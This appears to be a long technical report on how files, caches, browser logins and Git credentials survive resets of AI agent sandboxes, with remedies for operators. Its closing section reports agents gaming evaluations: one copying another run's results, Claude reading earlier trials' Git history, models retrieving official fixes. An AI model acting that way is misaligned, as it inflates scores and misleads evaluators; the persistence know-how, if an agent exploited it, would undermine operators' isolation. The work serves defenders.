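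Some agent sandboxes let the agent write only to the project folder, which operators usually keep when they reset the environment. pnpm then creates its store inside the project, at `node_modules/.pnpm-store`, instead of in the home directory. If the project is a bind mount, the store stays on the host when the operator deletes the sandbox. `git clean` usually skips the store too, because Git ignores `node_modules` in most JavaScript projects.

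uv's developers found that a cached environment can carry state even when nobody edits a package. uv keeps ready-made environments for command-line tools, and for some runs it added a small file to one of them that was meant to be temporary. The file was still there when a later run used the environment. The change uv's *Clear ephemeral overlays when running tools* removes it before reuse, although the developer who wrote the fix notes that the removal could still collide with another process starting at the same moment.

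### How a cache decides that an entry is still valid

Before using a cache entry, a program checks whether the entry still matches its source. Programs do this in several ways, and each fails to detect a different kind of change.

| Rule | Example | Change it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Name | uv's cache of packages from a plain folder of files | new contents under an old file name |
| Age | pnpm's cache for one-off commands, valid for a day | any change within the day |
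| Timestamp | uv's builds of a local project folder | edits to files whose time uv does not check |
| Lookup key | archives that a build service saves | anything that is not part of the key |
| Content hash | pnpm's store | changes to both the file and its recorded hash |

Astral's uv checks cached packages differently depending on where they came from. For packages from a registry, it follows the caching instructions in the server's replies. For a package from a Git repository, it uses the commit's hash, which identifies the exact source code. For a local folder, it looks by default at the modification times of three configuration files and at whether anyone has added or removed the `src` folder. If an agent changes only the program code, uv may therefore keep using the package it built before the change. Developers can add more files to the check or tell uv to rebuild a package every time.

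These rules were designed to detect changes to the source, and they are little help in detecting whether an earlier session altered the entry itself. If the name, key or timestamp still matches, the program uses whatever the entry now contains.

### Python's compiled files

Python translates each module (a file of code that other code can import) into a compact form called bytecode and saves it as a compiled file in a `__pycache__` folder next to the source. According to Python's *The import system*, Python also stores the source file's modification time and size in the compiled file. On the next import, Python compares both values with those of the current source file, and if they match, it loads the compiled file without reading the source.

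The recorded time has no fractions of a second. Bayer (2017) reported in *SourceLoader uses stale bytecode in case of equal mtime seconds* that Python therefore runs old code if someone changes a file twice within one second and its size stays the same. This can happen across a reset. Suppose a file contains the single line `LIMIT = 5`, which is 10 bytes with its line ending, and a fast automated harness resets the repository right after a test.

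| Time | Event | Value in source | Value in compiled file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:07.2 | The agent changes the limit | 9 | 5 |
| 12:00:07.4 | A test imports the module, and Python recompiles it | 9 | 9 |
| 12:00:07.8 | The harness restores the source with Git | 5 | 9 |
| next day | A new session imports the module | 5 | 9 |

At the last step both files have the time 12:00:07 and a size of 10 bytes, so Python uses the compiled file and the limit is 9. The first row assumes that Python had already compiled the original. Python recompiled at the second step because the source had a new time. The error lasts until someone changes the source again or deletes the compiled file. `git clean` usually skips that file, as it skips `node_modules`.

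According to a post on Python's forum, *Rules on bytecode generation*, Python does not read the compiled file when a user runs the source file directly. A direct run would therefore give 5 and an import 9, which could easily mislead a developer looking for the cause.

The coincidence is rare when people edit by hand. Nick Coghlan, a Python developer who took part in the discussion of Bayer's report, thought it was very unlikely and that it would most plausibly happen with an automatic reloader. Agents that edit, test and roll back many times a minute make it more likely, though the file sizes must still match. The report was still open in June 2021.

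*PEP 552* (Peterson, 2017) mentions that some distributors give all their source files the same timestamp so that every build produces identical output. Two versions of a file then differ only in their contents and perhaps their size. If the compiled files are on a volume and the operator installs a corrected source file of the same size, Python keeps running the old version because the timestamp and size still match, however much time separates the two versions.

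Peterson's proposal, which Python adopted in version 3.7, lets a compiled file contain a hash of its source instead of the time and size. In the "checked" form, Python hashes the source at every import and recompiles if the hash differs. This would catch both errors above. In the "unchecked" form, Python loads the compiled file without checking the source's contents, assuming that another program keeps the compiled file up to date. An operator can start Python with `--check-hash-based-pycs always` to make it check these files too, but the option does not affect files with timestamps.

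Python kept timestamps as the default because reading and hashing every source file takes longer. Nobody seems to have measured how much longer. In the mailing-list discussion *PEP 552*, the proposal's author had not measured the difference and expected it to vary with disk speed. uv can write compiled files in the checked form, according to *Added ability to select bytecode invalidation mode of generated .pyc*, but it also uses timestamps by default.

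Even the checked form verifies only the source, so if an earlier session damaged the compiled file but left its header intact, the source's hash still matches. Deleting the `__pycache__` folders before each session deals with all of these cases, and Python only has to recompile the modules. Setting `PYTHONDONTWRITEBYTECODE` stops Python from writing new compiled files, but Python still reads old ones.

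### Container build caches

Operators build the sandbox's image from a list of instructions, and Docker saves the result of each instruction as a layer. When someone rebuilds the image, Docker reuses a layer if its instruction hasn't changed. For instructions that copy files into the image, Docker also compares checksums that ignore the files' modification times, according to Docker's *Build cache invalidation*. Once one layer changes, Docker rebuilds all the layers after it.

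When Docker checks its cache for an instruction that runs a command, it compares only the text of the command. A step that updates the system's packages keeps the same text, so a rebuild can reuse outdated packages from months ago. A session can affect the build's result only if it can run builds with the same builder or change the files that go into the build. In Docker Sandboxes, layers that an agent builds should disappear with the sandbox and its private Docker engine.

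A cache mount is more open to change. It is a folder that Docker attaches while a build command runs and keeps afterwards. Docker's *Optimize cache usage in builds* describes its contents as cumulative across builds. Depot's *how to use cache mount to speed up docker builds* gives an example in which a build mounts pnpm's store, which the install command can read and change. The packages that pnpm installs from the store become part of the image, though the folder itself does not. An altered file in a cache mount can therefore end up in every container that the operator creates from the new image.

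Projects can share a cache mount without intending to. Docker identifies the mount by its path in the build unless the build instructions give it an identifier, and projects that use the same tool tend to use the same path. Giving each project's mount a separate identifier prevents this.

The usual clean-up commands treat layers and cache mounts differently.

| Operation | Cached layers | Cache mounts |
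|---|---|---|
| `docker build --no-cache` | ignores them for this build | keeps and uses them |
| `docker image prune --all` | keeps the build cache | keeps |
| `docker builder prune --filter type=exec.cachemount` | keeps | deletes if unused |
| `docker builder prune --all` | deletes if unused | deletes if unused |

An operator who uses `--no-cache` to get a clean image can still end up with packages from the cache mount in the first row. The flag makes Docker run the install command again, and the package manager uses whatever it finds in the mount. In an ordinary rebuild, Docker may skip that command because its layer is still valid, and then nothing reads the mount. Each builder also has its own cache, so an operator with several builders has to clean each of them.

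### Restoration by key

A continuous-integration (CI) service runs a project's builds and tests automatically, usually on a new machine for each job. The machine itself carries nothing over. To avoid downloading everything again, the service can save chosen folders and restore them in the next job:

1. The job calculates a key, typically from the operating system's name and a hash of the lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package.
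2. The service looks for an archive under that key and unpacks it on the new machine.
3. The job installs its packages, and the package manager uses what is already there.
4. If there was no archive under the key, the service packs the folders at the end of the job and uploads them.

Step 4 saves the folders as they are at the end of the job, including anything the job added or changed. Suppose an agent runs a job on Monday and leaves an altered package in the cache folder. On Tuesday, another job starts on a new machine with the same lockfile. The key is the same, so the service restores Monday's folder, including the altered package. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, a job cannot overwrite an archive already saved under the same key, so a clean job on Wednesday would not replace Monday's archive.

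Changing the lockfile produces a new key, but this may not remove an old alteration from the cache. Many projects also list fallback keys, such as the operating system's name alone, and the service then restores the most recent archive whose key begins with that name. When the job ends, the service saves the folder under the new key, with the old alteration still inside.

The archive belongs to T(W), the first section's term for the places to which outside programs copy what a session wrote. Replacing the whole machine does not remove it. To keep it from being restored, the operator has to delete it or change a part of the key that all the fallback keys share.

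Cache mounts normally stay with the builder, so a new CI machine starts without them. The add-on *BuildKit Cache Dance*, from reproducible-containers, extracts them after one build and inserts them into the next, for instance to keep system packages or Go's build cache. Teams that adopt it get faster builds and a way for state to persist between builds that their CI service did not have before.

pnpm supports a more direct arrangement, in which several CI machines use one store on a network drive. There is no archive and no key. A change by one job is visible to the others at once, including those already running.

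### What the remedies cost and miss

| Remedy | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each session | repeated downloads and builds | package proxies, CI archives |
| Read-only cache that a trusted job fills | upkeep when packages change | errors in the trusted job, existing hard links |
| Content hash checked at each use | reading every file | altered hash records, output with no known hash |
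| Deletion between sessions | slow next start, also for other users | copies and links elsewhere |

A separate cache is the easiest to reason about because nobody has to judge which old entries are sound. The operator points the package manager to a folder that the reset deletes. With uv's `--no-cache` option, each command gets its own temporary cache. Starting with an empty cache may add little time for prebuilt packages, though building packages from source is slower. Astral reports that CI jobs often finish faster when they download prebuilt packages again than when they restore them from a saved cache.

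For CI, Astral recommends `uv cache prune --ci`, which removes downloaded wheels and keeps those that uv built from source. This works against isolation, because an operator could check the downloaded wheels against the registry, while the wheels that remain were built in whatever environment the earlier job had. An operator who cares most about independent runs would keep the downloads and rebuild the rest.

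A read-only cache suits groups of sessions that need the same packages. With the `frozenStore` setting, pnpm installs packages from a store without writing to it. The store must already contain every package and the results of any approved build scripts, and no other process may change it during an installation. The trusted job therefore has to prepare a new store and switch to it between sessions.

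It also has to use only files that agents cannot edit. If it runs build scripts from a repository where an agent has been working, the agent's changes go into the store as approved content. Existing hard links are a second gap, because an agent can still change the linked files through the project folder.

Hash checks let sessions share a writable cache and still detect damage. pnpm runs its check by default, but its documentation says the check only protects against accidental corruption. Someone who can write to the store can change both a file and the record pnpm uses to verify it, so pnpm recommends sharing a store only among users and jobs that trust each other. The check is stronger if the expected hashes are stored where the session cannot write. A lockfile in the agent's own repository does not qualify, because the agent can edit it.

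Removing cached state requires deleting more than the cache folder. Deleting pnpm's store removes only one name of each hard-linked file, so an edited file remains in every project that links to it. The operator also has to delete and reinstall those projects' packages. `uv cache clean` empties uv's cache, while `uv cache prune` removes only unused entries and environments that uv can recreate. Both wait for other uv commands to finish and fail after five minutes by default. If a reset script ignores that failure, the next session will start with the old cache in place.

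## What the documentation shows: browser profiles and credential helpers

When an agent signs in to a website or pushes code to a server, it uses a cookie or an access token that lets it act under an account. If a copy is stored somewhere the reset doesn't clear, the next session can use the same account without signing in. Browsers keep this data in a profile folder. Git gets passwords and tokens from a credential helper, a program that stores them.

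### What a browser profile holds

Google builds Chrome on the open-source browser Chromium. Chromium's *User Data Directory* describes the folder where both browsers keep their local data, with a subfolder for each profile. A profile can hold:

- cookies, small values that a site sets and the browser sends back with each request, often including one that keeps the user signed in
- local storage and databases, where a site's scripts save data and sometimes sign-in tokens
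- service workers, scripts that a site installs in the browser and that can answer later requests from stored copies
- extensions and their settings
- saved passwords, bookmarks and history
- caches of downloaded pages and images

The usual ways of cleaning a browser remove different parts of this. The table assumes a profile on disk.

| Operation | Cookies | Local storage, databases, service workers | Extensions, saved passwords | Cached files |
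|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the browser | deletes those without an expiry date | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Delete cookies only | deletes | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Delete cookies and site data in Chrome's settings | deletes | deletes | keeps | keeps unless selected |
| Open an isolated context | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Delete the profile folder | deletes | deletes | deletes | keeps if they lie elsewhere |

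Deleting only the cookies can leave a user signed in, because some sites keep their token in local storage. A leftover service worker can serve the wrong pages even when no account is involved. Suppose an agent builds a web application that installs a service worker, and opens it at port 3000 on its own machine. In a later session, the agent builds a different application and opens it at the same address. If the browser profile survived, the old service worker may still answer requests, and the agent sees pages from the first application while it debugs the second.

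An isolated context is a second, empty set of cookies and storage in the same browser, much like a private window. Pages opened there can't read the profile's data, so R, the set of places a later session reads, no longer includes the profile. The data stays on disk, and any session that opens the browser without an isolated context can read it.

Deleting a Chromium profile folder can leave its cache behind. On Linux, if the profile is under `~/.config`, as an ordinary Chrome profile is, Chromium puts the cache in a matching folder under `~/.cache`. If an operator deletes only the profile folder and restarts Chrome, the new profile uses the old cache folder. macOS separates them in a similar way. On Windows, and for profiles in most other locations, the cache is inside the profile folder and is deleted with it.

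### Which browser tools keep the profile by default

Playwright is Microsoft's software for controlling browsers. Its MCP server lets an agent open pages, click and type. According to Playwright's *Profile & State*, this server keeps a persistent profile by default, so cookies and logins carry over from one session to the next. Playwright's command-line tool instead keeps the profile in memory by default and loses it when the browser closes, unless the user adds the `--persistent` option, according to *Sessions & Dashboard*.

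Other tools also differ in whether they keep browser profiles. Chrome for Developers documents that Chrome DevTools for agents, Google's MCP server for inspecting web pages, uses a persistent folder unless the user asks for an isolated one. Stagehand, an automation library, uses a temporary profile that it deletes on shutdown, according to its *User data*. Browser Use, a framework for web agents, starts a browser on its own cloud service by default and gives local Chromium a temporary profile.

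| Tool | Default profile | Location on Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Playwright MCP | persistent | `~/.cache/ms-playwright-mcp/mcp-{channel}-{workspace-hash}` |
| Playwright command-line tool | in memory | none |
| Chrome DevTools for agents | persistent | `~/.cache/chrome-devtools-mcp/chrome-profile` |
| Stagehand, local browser | temporary | a generated folder |
| Browser Use, default | cloud browser | on the provider's machines |
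| Browser Use, local Chromium | temporary | a generated folder |

Both persistent profiles are in `~/.cache`, where uv also keeps its packages on Linux. An operator who mounts that whole folder as a volume to avoid downloading packages again also keeps the agent's browser logins. Mounting only uv's subfolder avoids this.

Playwright's profile folder name includes a hash derived from the workspace directory, so each project gets its own profile, but successive sessions on the same project share it. If Playwright calculates the hash from the workspace's path, as the documentation's wording suggests, unrelated tasks would also share a profile when a harness places every task at `/workspace`. The default profile path for Chrome DevTools doesn't include the project, so all of a user's projects share one profile.

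The location has also changed. In older instructions hosted by Mintlify, the profile folder has no hash in its name and sits in a parent folder called `ms-playwright`. On another Playwright page, the name includes the hash, but the parent folder is still the old one. A reset script that deletes one fixed path may have stopped working after an upgrade, and it would report no error, since deleting a missing folder usually counts as success.

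With the `--isolated` option, Playwright's server starts each session with an empty browser profile and discards it when the browser closes or the server restarts. An operator can still load a file of saved logins at the start, which Playwright's *Storage & Authentication* describes as holding cookies and local storage. The agent can create such a file itself if the operator has switched on the server's storage tools. If the agent saves `auth-state.json` in a project folder that the host keeps, the login survives even though the browser profile doesn't.

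Stagehand also keeps any profile folder the user specifies. Its example puts the folder inside the project, at `./browser-data`, and its documentation advises users to treat the folder as a credential and keep it out of version control. Many developers will do that by adding the folder to the project's ignore list, which can also keep `git clean` from deleting the profile.

### Browsers outside the sandbox

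Deleting a sandbox deletes a browser profile only if the profile is stored inside it. In Docker Sandboxes, agents reach MCP servers through a gateway on the host, and Docker states that local servers registered there also run on the host. If a user registers Playwright's server this way, its default profile goes into the host user's cache folder. Removing the sandbox or running Docker's reset command would then leave every login in that profile in place.

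Several tools can also attach to a browser that is already running. For environments where automatic connection doesn't work, such as sandboxes, Chrome for Developers suggests starting Chrome manually with a debugging port and a profile folder, which is `/tmp/chrome-profile-stable` in the Linux example. The agent then works in that browser, and resetting the sandbox doesn't affect the browser's files or memory.

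Browser Use can attach to the user's open Chrome, with all its tabs and logins. Its documentation warns that code the model writes can read the cookies. A safer mode starts a new Chrome on a temporary copy of a named profile. agent-browser, a command-line tool for agents, makes a similar temporary copy when the user names a profile. Copying keeps the agent's changes out of the original profile, but every session still starts with the original's logins.

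A running browser can also carry state between agents. Browser Use normally stops the browser at the end of a run, but setting `keep_alive=True` leaves it open, so several agents can use it one after another. A search of the disk for old profiles would find nothing unusual, because the state passes between agents in the browser's memory.

Cloud services keep profiles on their own servers. With AWS, an explicit save command writes cookies and local storage to a stored profile, so an operator can search the harness's code for that command. H Company, which sells computer-use agents, offers a default profile that carries a user's browser state across sessions with no set-up. Its profiles belong to an organisation, any agent in the organisation can load one, and they last until someone deletes them. An operator using this kind of service has to check the account's list of profiles, because no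 local file shows that a profile exists.

### Browser sync

When a user turns on sync, Chrome copies bookmarks, saved passwords, extensions and settings to their Google account. Cookies normally stay on the machine. As with the synced folders described earlier, a more thorough deletion can bring the synced data back.

Suppose an agent installs an extension in a Chrome browser with sync turned on. If the operator removes the extension through Chrome's menu, Chrome syncs the removal to the account. If the operator instead deletes the profile folder and later signs a new profile in to the same account, Chrome has no record of a removal and downloads the extension again.

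The simplest protection is to give agents a profile with no browser account. Browser Use comes close to this by turning sync off in its temporary copies of a user's profile. When it attaches to the user's open Chrome, it leaves the sync setting unchanged. An operator who has already synced unwanted data has to remove it from the account before starting a new profile.

### Git's three requests

Browser profiles are mostly used for websites, while many agents depend on Git's credential helpers for access to code. Git sends a helper one of three requests: "get" to retrieve a matching credential, "store" to save one, and "erase" to remove one.

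1. Git sends a get request with the server's name.
2. The helper returns a username and password, or nothing. If it returns nothing, Git tries the next helper and finally prompts the user.
3. Git sends the credential to the server.
4. If the server accepts it, Git sends the helper a store request. If the server refuses it, Git sends an erase request.

Git sends a credential helper no signal when a session ends. It sends a delete request only after a server rejects a credential, so a working credential stays in the helper until it times out or someone removes it.

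By default, Git ignores the repository's path when it looks up a web credential. A password saved for `example.com/foo.git` therefore works for `example.com/bar.git`, and a later session on another project can use it if the account has access. The setting `useHttpPath` makes Git treat the two repositories separately.

Step 4 can copy a credential to a place the operator didn't intend. Hickford, a Git contributor, explains that when several helpers are configured, Git stores an accepted credential in all of them. If an operator adds a helper that supplies a short-lived token, and the image already has a helper that writes to a file, the file will also contain the token after the first successful push. The operator can prevent this by putting an empty helper entry before the new one, which clears the list of earlier helpers. Git also lets a program mark a credential as "ephemeral" to indicate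 that helpers should not save it.

### A file, a timed cache and a keychain

Git comes with two helpers for saving credentials, and others use the operating system's keychain, an encrypted store for passwords.

| Helper | Where it keeps credentials | Encrypted on disk | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| `store` | usually `~/.git-credentials` | no | until someone erases them |
| `cache` | memory of a background process | nothing on disk | 15 minutes by default |
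| Keychain helper | the operating system's keychain | yes | until someone erases them |

Git reads two files for the `store` helper, `~/.git-credentials` and then `~/.config/git/credentials`. A clean-up script that deletes only the first can leave an old password in the second, which Git will then use. An erase request removes a matching credential from both files. If the home directory is on a volume, both files remain after the container is removed.

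The `cache` helper keeps credentials in a background process and writes no password to disk. Other programs reach that process through a socket, a special file for communication on the same machine. The default socket is under `~/.cache/git`. On a Linux host, a container that mounts this folder and runs under the same user may be able to reach the host's process. Restarting the machine or running `git credential-cache exit` ends the process.

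A keychain protects a password from someone who copies the disk, but it does little to keep the password from a later session. That session can send a get request to the keychain helper, which returns the password in usable form unless the operating system first prompts a person for approval.

The timed cache leaves the least behind, but people may not choose it. In a proposal to change the manual's wording, Hickford wrote that many users prefer `store` to `cache` because it is more convenient. This is one contributor's impression, without a count to support it, but the same reason could plausibly apply to agents, since an agent working for hours would need the password again whenever the cache expired.

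### Requests that a container passes to the host

A development container can use the host's credential helper, so users don't have to sign in again after a rebuild. Visual Studio Code's *Sharing Git credentials with your container* says the Dev Containers extension sets this up automatically if the host has a helper. The extension also copies the host's Git settings file into the container.

An error message in the forum post *Private Hugo Module plus Dev Containers pass-through authentication* shows part of the mechanism. A helper inside the container receives Git's `get` request and tries to pass it to the host through a pipe, a communication channel between two programs. In the poster's case, the helper returned an error indicating that no pipe was configured. Forwarding may therefore work for one process in a container and fail for another, depending on how each one started, so a failed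 test from a single terminal doesn't show that the agent has no access.

According to Visual Studio Code's documentation, the container can reuse credentials entered on the host "and vice versa". If someone types a password in the container and the server accepts it, Git sends a store request and the helper on the host saves the password. Deleting the container removes the small helper but leaves the password on the host. The next container gets a new small helper, which retrieves the password from the host.

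The host's credential store is in both W and R, as defined in the first section, even though no folder connects it to the container. A list of mounts won't include it, and a search of the container's disk will reveal it only if the searcher checks which credential helper Git is set to use.

For repositories that use SSH keys, Visual Studio Code forwards the host's SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and signs with them on request. The keys don't enter the container, but every later container can get signatures from the SSH agent as long as it is running and holds them. The extension can also share keys for signing commits.

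Other editors may behave differently with the same configuration file. In the forum thread *Git credentials are not remembered inside dev container*, a Cursor staff member said that the company's AI code editor did not forward custom Git credentials into containers, though it did support SSH forwarding. Operators therefore have to test the editor they use.

### Fifteen minutes of cache and a reset every five

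Suppose an operator resets the sandbox every five minutes, and the sandbox forwards Git's requests to a `cache` helper on the host. The cache process runs outside the sandbox and keeps credentials for the default 900 seconds. Session 1 runs from minute 0 to minute 5, session 2 from minute 5 to minute 10, and so on. At minute 1, someone enters a token, the server accepts it, and the helper saves it until minute 16.

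If no later session uses the token, sessions 2 and 3 could authenticate at any point, and session 4 could do so only in its first minute. That makes three later sessions. In general, with a lifetime L, a reset interval I, and a token saved s minutes into the first session, the number of later sessions with at least some access is

n = ⌈(s + L) / I⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here n = ⌈16 / 5⌉ − 1 = 3.

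Using a cached credential can keep it alive past the configured timeout. Ratliff (2021), in *git credential cache timeout questions*, described a cache with a 12-hour limit whose credentials often still worked 16 hours later. Jeff King, a Git developer, explained that a get request doesn't change the expiry time, but Git sends a store request after every successful login, even when the credential came from the helper, and each store request restarts the timeout. The cache's source code in Git 2.51, *credential-cache--daemon.c*, still works this way.

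| Use after session 1 | Cache entry expires | Later sessions that can authenticate |
|---|---|---|
| None | minute 16 | 3 |
| Session 3 logs in once, at minute 12 | minute 27 | 5 |
| Every session logs in one minute after it starts | never, while this continues | all, as long as the server accepts the token |
| The same, but the server's limit is minute 60 | keeps moving | 11 |

In the second row, session 6 runs from minute 25 to minute 30 and has access for its first two minutes. In the last row, session 12 is the final one to succeed. Session 13 gets the token from the cache at minute 61, but the server rejects it and Git calls the helper to erase it. If the cache process had run inside the sandbox and ended at each reset, the count would have been zero in every row.

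A program outside the agent's session can restart a credential's expiry timer. Ratliff traced the long-lived credentials to a Git tool left open overnight that refreshed in the background. A similar tool on the operator's desktop could keep an agent's credential alive between sessions. King added that there was no practical way to see how much time a credential had left. An operator who needs a firm limit should therefore run the exit command at each reset.

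Cramer (2021), in *git-credential-cache inner workings*, found the same behaviour in automated builds. Each job received a fresh token with 45 to 60 minutes left. Git asks its helpers before it asks the program that supplied these tokens, so a job could take the previous job's token from the cache and then store it again. When jobs followed each other quickly, the cache sometimes still held a token that had expired on the server, and the job failed. These failures led Cramer's team to notice the reuse. If the old tokens had still been valid, the jobs would have succeeded with an earlier job's credential, and the team would have had no reason to investigate.

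### Deleting a credential and revoking it

Deleting a credential removes one copy, whereas revoking it makes the server reject every copy. The two are easy to confuse because both make the agent's own browser or Git prompt for a login again.

If a session saves a browser's cookies to a file in the project folder, deleting the browser profile doesn't invalidate them. The server still accepts a cookie from the file until the cookie's session expires at the server or someone ends it there. The same applies to a token that a developer pasted into a command and Bash saved in its history.

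How long this lasts depends on the service. According to Git's manual, personal access tokens, which users create as substitutes for passwords, typically last weeks or months. Hickford mentions lifetimes of years for these tokens and hours for the access tokens of OAuth, a system that gives an application limited access without the user's password. Access may continue long after the first OAuth access token expires, because Git's cache can also hold a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens.

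For websites, it is easier to sign out or revoke the session before deleting the browser profile. Signing out normally requires the cookie, which the server uses to identify the session to end. An operator who deletes the profile first may have to find the session in the account's security settings, where several agent sessions can look alike.

Signing out doesn't always invalidate a token, because some services check only its signature and expiry date. Such a token works until it expires. The reliable test is to copy a test account's token, revoke the original, and try the copy against the server. Neither signing out nor revoking a token undoes changes made to the account during a session, which is a separate problem when evaluation runs reuse accounts.

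### Credentials that a proxy adds

A different arrangement keeps the credential out of the sandbox from the start. The agent's requests pass through a proxy, a program that receives network requests and forwards them, and the proxy adds the credential on the way. Docker Sandboxes does this on the user's computer, and Cloudflare offers it for its hosted sandboxes. In Cloudflare's example, the steps are:

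1. The agent sends an ordinary request to a private code server, with no token.
2. The proxy recognises the server's name and copies the request.
3. It adds a header containing a secret that the operator stored outside the sandbox.
4. It forwards the request and returns the server's reply to the agent.

The agent can use the code server but has no token that it could save to a file, so a search of the sandbox after the session should find none. The operator can end the sandbox's access by removing the rule from the proxy, without having to track down forgotten copies of a token in old volumes.

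The access survives a reset as long as the rule exists. Each new sandbox under the rule can act on the server, and a session on an unrelated task has the same rights as the first. Cloudflare's sample rule matches a whole server, much as Git's default lookup does. The operator writes the rule as program code, so it can be narrower and check, for example, which repository the request concerns. Tying each rule to one session and deleting it at the reset would prevent any access from carrying over.

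Credentials can also enter the sandbox through the server's replies. If an agent logs in to a website through a browser inside the sandbox, the browser saves the site's login cookie in its profile. H Company's vaults supply the password when the agent fills in a login form, so the operator does not have to store it in a profile, but the resulting cookie is still a working credential. A service that issues tokens on request could also return one to the agent, so the credential in the proxy should not have permission to create others.

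Docker's proxy adds credentials only to web traffic and forwards other connections unchanged. A database that expects a password over its own protocol must therefore get it another way, often from a settings file, which puts a secret back inside the sandbox.

All the other persistence paths are unchanged, including the contents of any Docker sandbox that nobody has removed. MCP servers on the host have their own storage and possibly their own logins. Cloudflare identifies a sandbox by name, and a program that requests that name while the sandbox is running gets the same sandbox. If an operator names the sandbox after the project instead of the session, a second agent can get the first one's files and running processes, even when neither contains a credential.

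## Reported cases of runs that found what earlier runs had left

Documentation shows where state could survive a reset, and a case report can show that it did survive and that a later run used it. Case reports can't show how often this happens, because nobody counts the runs in which leftover state went unnoticed, and a team that finds such a problem may fix it without publishing anything. Published cases probably also overrepresent agents that search for old files, because a search leaves a command in the run's log, while a program that loads an old settings file when it starts may leave no trace there.

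In a complete case, an earlier run wrote something, the reset missed it, a later run read it, and that changed what the later run did. Some of the reports below establish all four steps, while others show only that files survived or that state had a way to pass between runs.

### Results and commits from earlier runs

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, give the most detailed account. They built a benchmark from five research papers published in 2025. For each paper, they gave an agent the datasets, the baseline methods and the scoring scripts, withheld the paper's own method, and asked the agent to beat the baselines. One task, on explaining the predictions of models that work with time series, required synthetic data. An agent running in Claude Code failed to generate it and went looking for a copy:

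1. It searched the benchmark's folder on the machine for directories with the missing dataset's name.
2. The search returned five directories, all from earlier agent runs.
3. The agent copied about 6 MB of files from one of them into its own workspace. They contained importance scores, features and model outputs that the earlier run had computed.

Garikaparthi and colleagues call this unambiguous cheating. The agent had written in its log that it would try the folder "if it exists from the previous run". Its own run continued an earlier session, so it may have expected to find its own files, but the directory it copied from belonged to a different run. Whatever the agent intended, it skipped work that other agents had done from scratch, so the runs cannot be compared fairly.

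The old results survived in ordinary folders. The search command started from what looks like a Windows drive, and the researchers recommend Docker containers or substitute Windows drives as a fix, so the agent probably ran directly on a Windows machine that kept every run's workspace under one parent folder. An operator who checked only the new workspace would have found it clean, because the old results were in neighboring folders.

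The researchers studied the logs of more than 35 trials and used an auditing agent that reads logs, commit histories and file changes after each run. They do not say whether a person or this agent noticed the copying. They found the problem while setting up the benchmark and report that they fixed it for all final runs. Their published results list no valid submission by Claude Code on this task, so the copied files did not raise a reported score.

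In January 2026, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* described internal evaluations in which Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the Git history from previous trials. The guide does not explain how the trials came to share a history, but a Git reset that left an earlier attempt's commits in the repository would be enough to cause this.

Anthropic doesn't report how many trials were affected or how much scores changed, so this case is much less detailed than the benchmark one. It is still credible, because the company is reporting a flaw that inflated its own model's results. As a general remedy, Anthropic recommends starting every trial from a clean environment. It doesn't explain in the guide how it noticed the problem, though it recommends reading the records of many trials and says it built tools for doing so.

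A solution that an agent finds in Git history may have come with the environment rather than from an earlier run. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents by reinforcement learning, a model working on the web framework Django used Git to display the official fix and then applied it. On other tasks, models copied the code they were supposed to write from an old build folder or a second source directory. This material was all part of the original environment, so even a perfect reset would have restored it for every run. The researchers had to delete it from the environment itself.

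Evaluators can tell the two problems apart by inspecting a new environment before any agent has worked in it. They need to correct the image if the solution is already there, and the reset if it appears only after a run.

### A home directory and an outdated address

Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, report two separate failures in one harness. Ouroboros is a coding agent that can rewrite its own harness, though the team froze its code for benchmark runs. One benchmark was GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. Early GAIA runs inherited the operator's home directory, so an agent retrying a question could leave files on the operator's real desktop.

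The paper shows that runs could write to a place that outlasted them and that other runs shared, but it does not report that a later run opened one of these files. Retries make this more serious because a file left by the first attempt concerns the same question the second attempt has to answer. The team lists a separate agent memory for each question among its GAIA settings, but this would not prevent a later run from finding the files, because the desktop is not part of that memory.

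Razzhigaev and colleagues changed the program that launches the runs so that it gives them isolated folders for user files and places any attachments there. They acknowledge that this corrects only the path they observed and that complete isolation needs a stronger sandbox. A separate folder determines where programs save files by default, but an agent can still open another location if the operating system permits it. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the same harness ran inside a separate container for each task, so how well it isolated its runs depended on the benchmark.

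The other failure occurred during development for OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop tasks in virtual machines. Resetting a virtual machine gave it a new network address, but the part of the program that carried out the task kept the old address. With several tasks running at once, agents acted on the wrong machines. An invented example with two tasks shows how this can happen:

| Step | Machine for task A | Machine for task B | Address that A's agent uses |
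|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reset | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| After A's reset | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| After B's reset | 13 | 11 | 11 |

In the last row, A's agent clicks and types on B's machine. B's final state reflects the work of two agents, and A's machine is untouched. Both resets restored the machines' disks correctly. The leftover state was an address in the harness's memory, so a search of the two virtual machines before the tasks began would have found nothing wrong.

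The team fixed this by passing on the new address after every reset and verifying it, and the problem no longer appeared. Razzhigaev and colleagues discuss both failures as part of their audits of run records but do not say who or what first noticed them.

The team faced a different problem on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, where both Ouroboros and the competing agent Codex sometimes found the official solution through a web search or Git history. The team removed every task on which either agent had done this from both agents' results. Of the remaining 655 tasks, Ouroboros solved 58.2% and Codex 59.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Evaluators who discover leftover state after a long experiment could filter their results in the same way if their logs show which runs used it.

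### Containers that outlast sessions

Leftover files can accumulate for months if a container stays in use and nobody checks its disk. A user of the code editor Cursor described this in the forum thread *Devcontainer `/tmp/cursor-sandbox-cache` grew to ~1.15 TB inside OrbStack/Docker writable layers*. The user worked on Rust projects in two development containers on a Mac. Cursor's sandbox saved build caches in folders under `/tmp`, which was part of each container's writable layer. These folders survived restarts, and Cursor had no routine for deleting them.

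| | First container | Second container |
|---|---|---|
| Build caches | 999 GB | 147 GB |
| Cache folders | 264 | 11 |
| Writable layer before clean-up | 1.08 TB | 160 GB |
| Writable layer after clean-up | 15.1 GB | 3.93 GB |

In the first container, folders more than a week old took up 978 GB, and the oldest dated from February 2026. The user investigated because a 2 TB disk was nearly full. Cleaning the project folders had freed little space because the caches were stored elsewhere.

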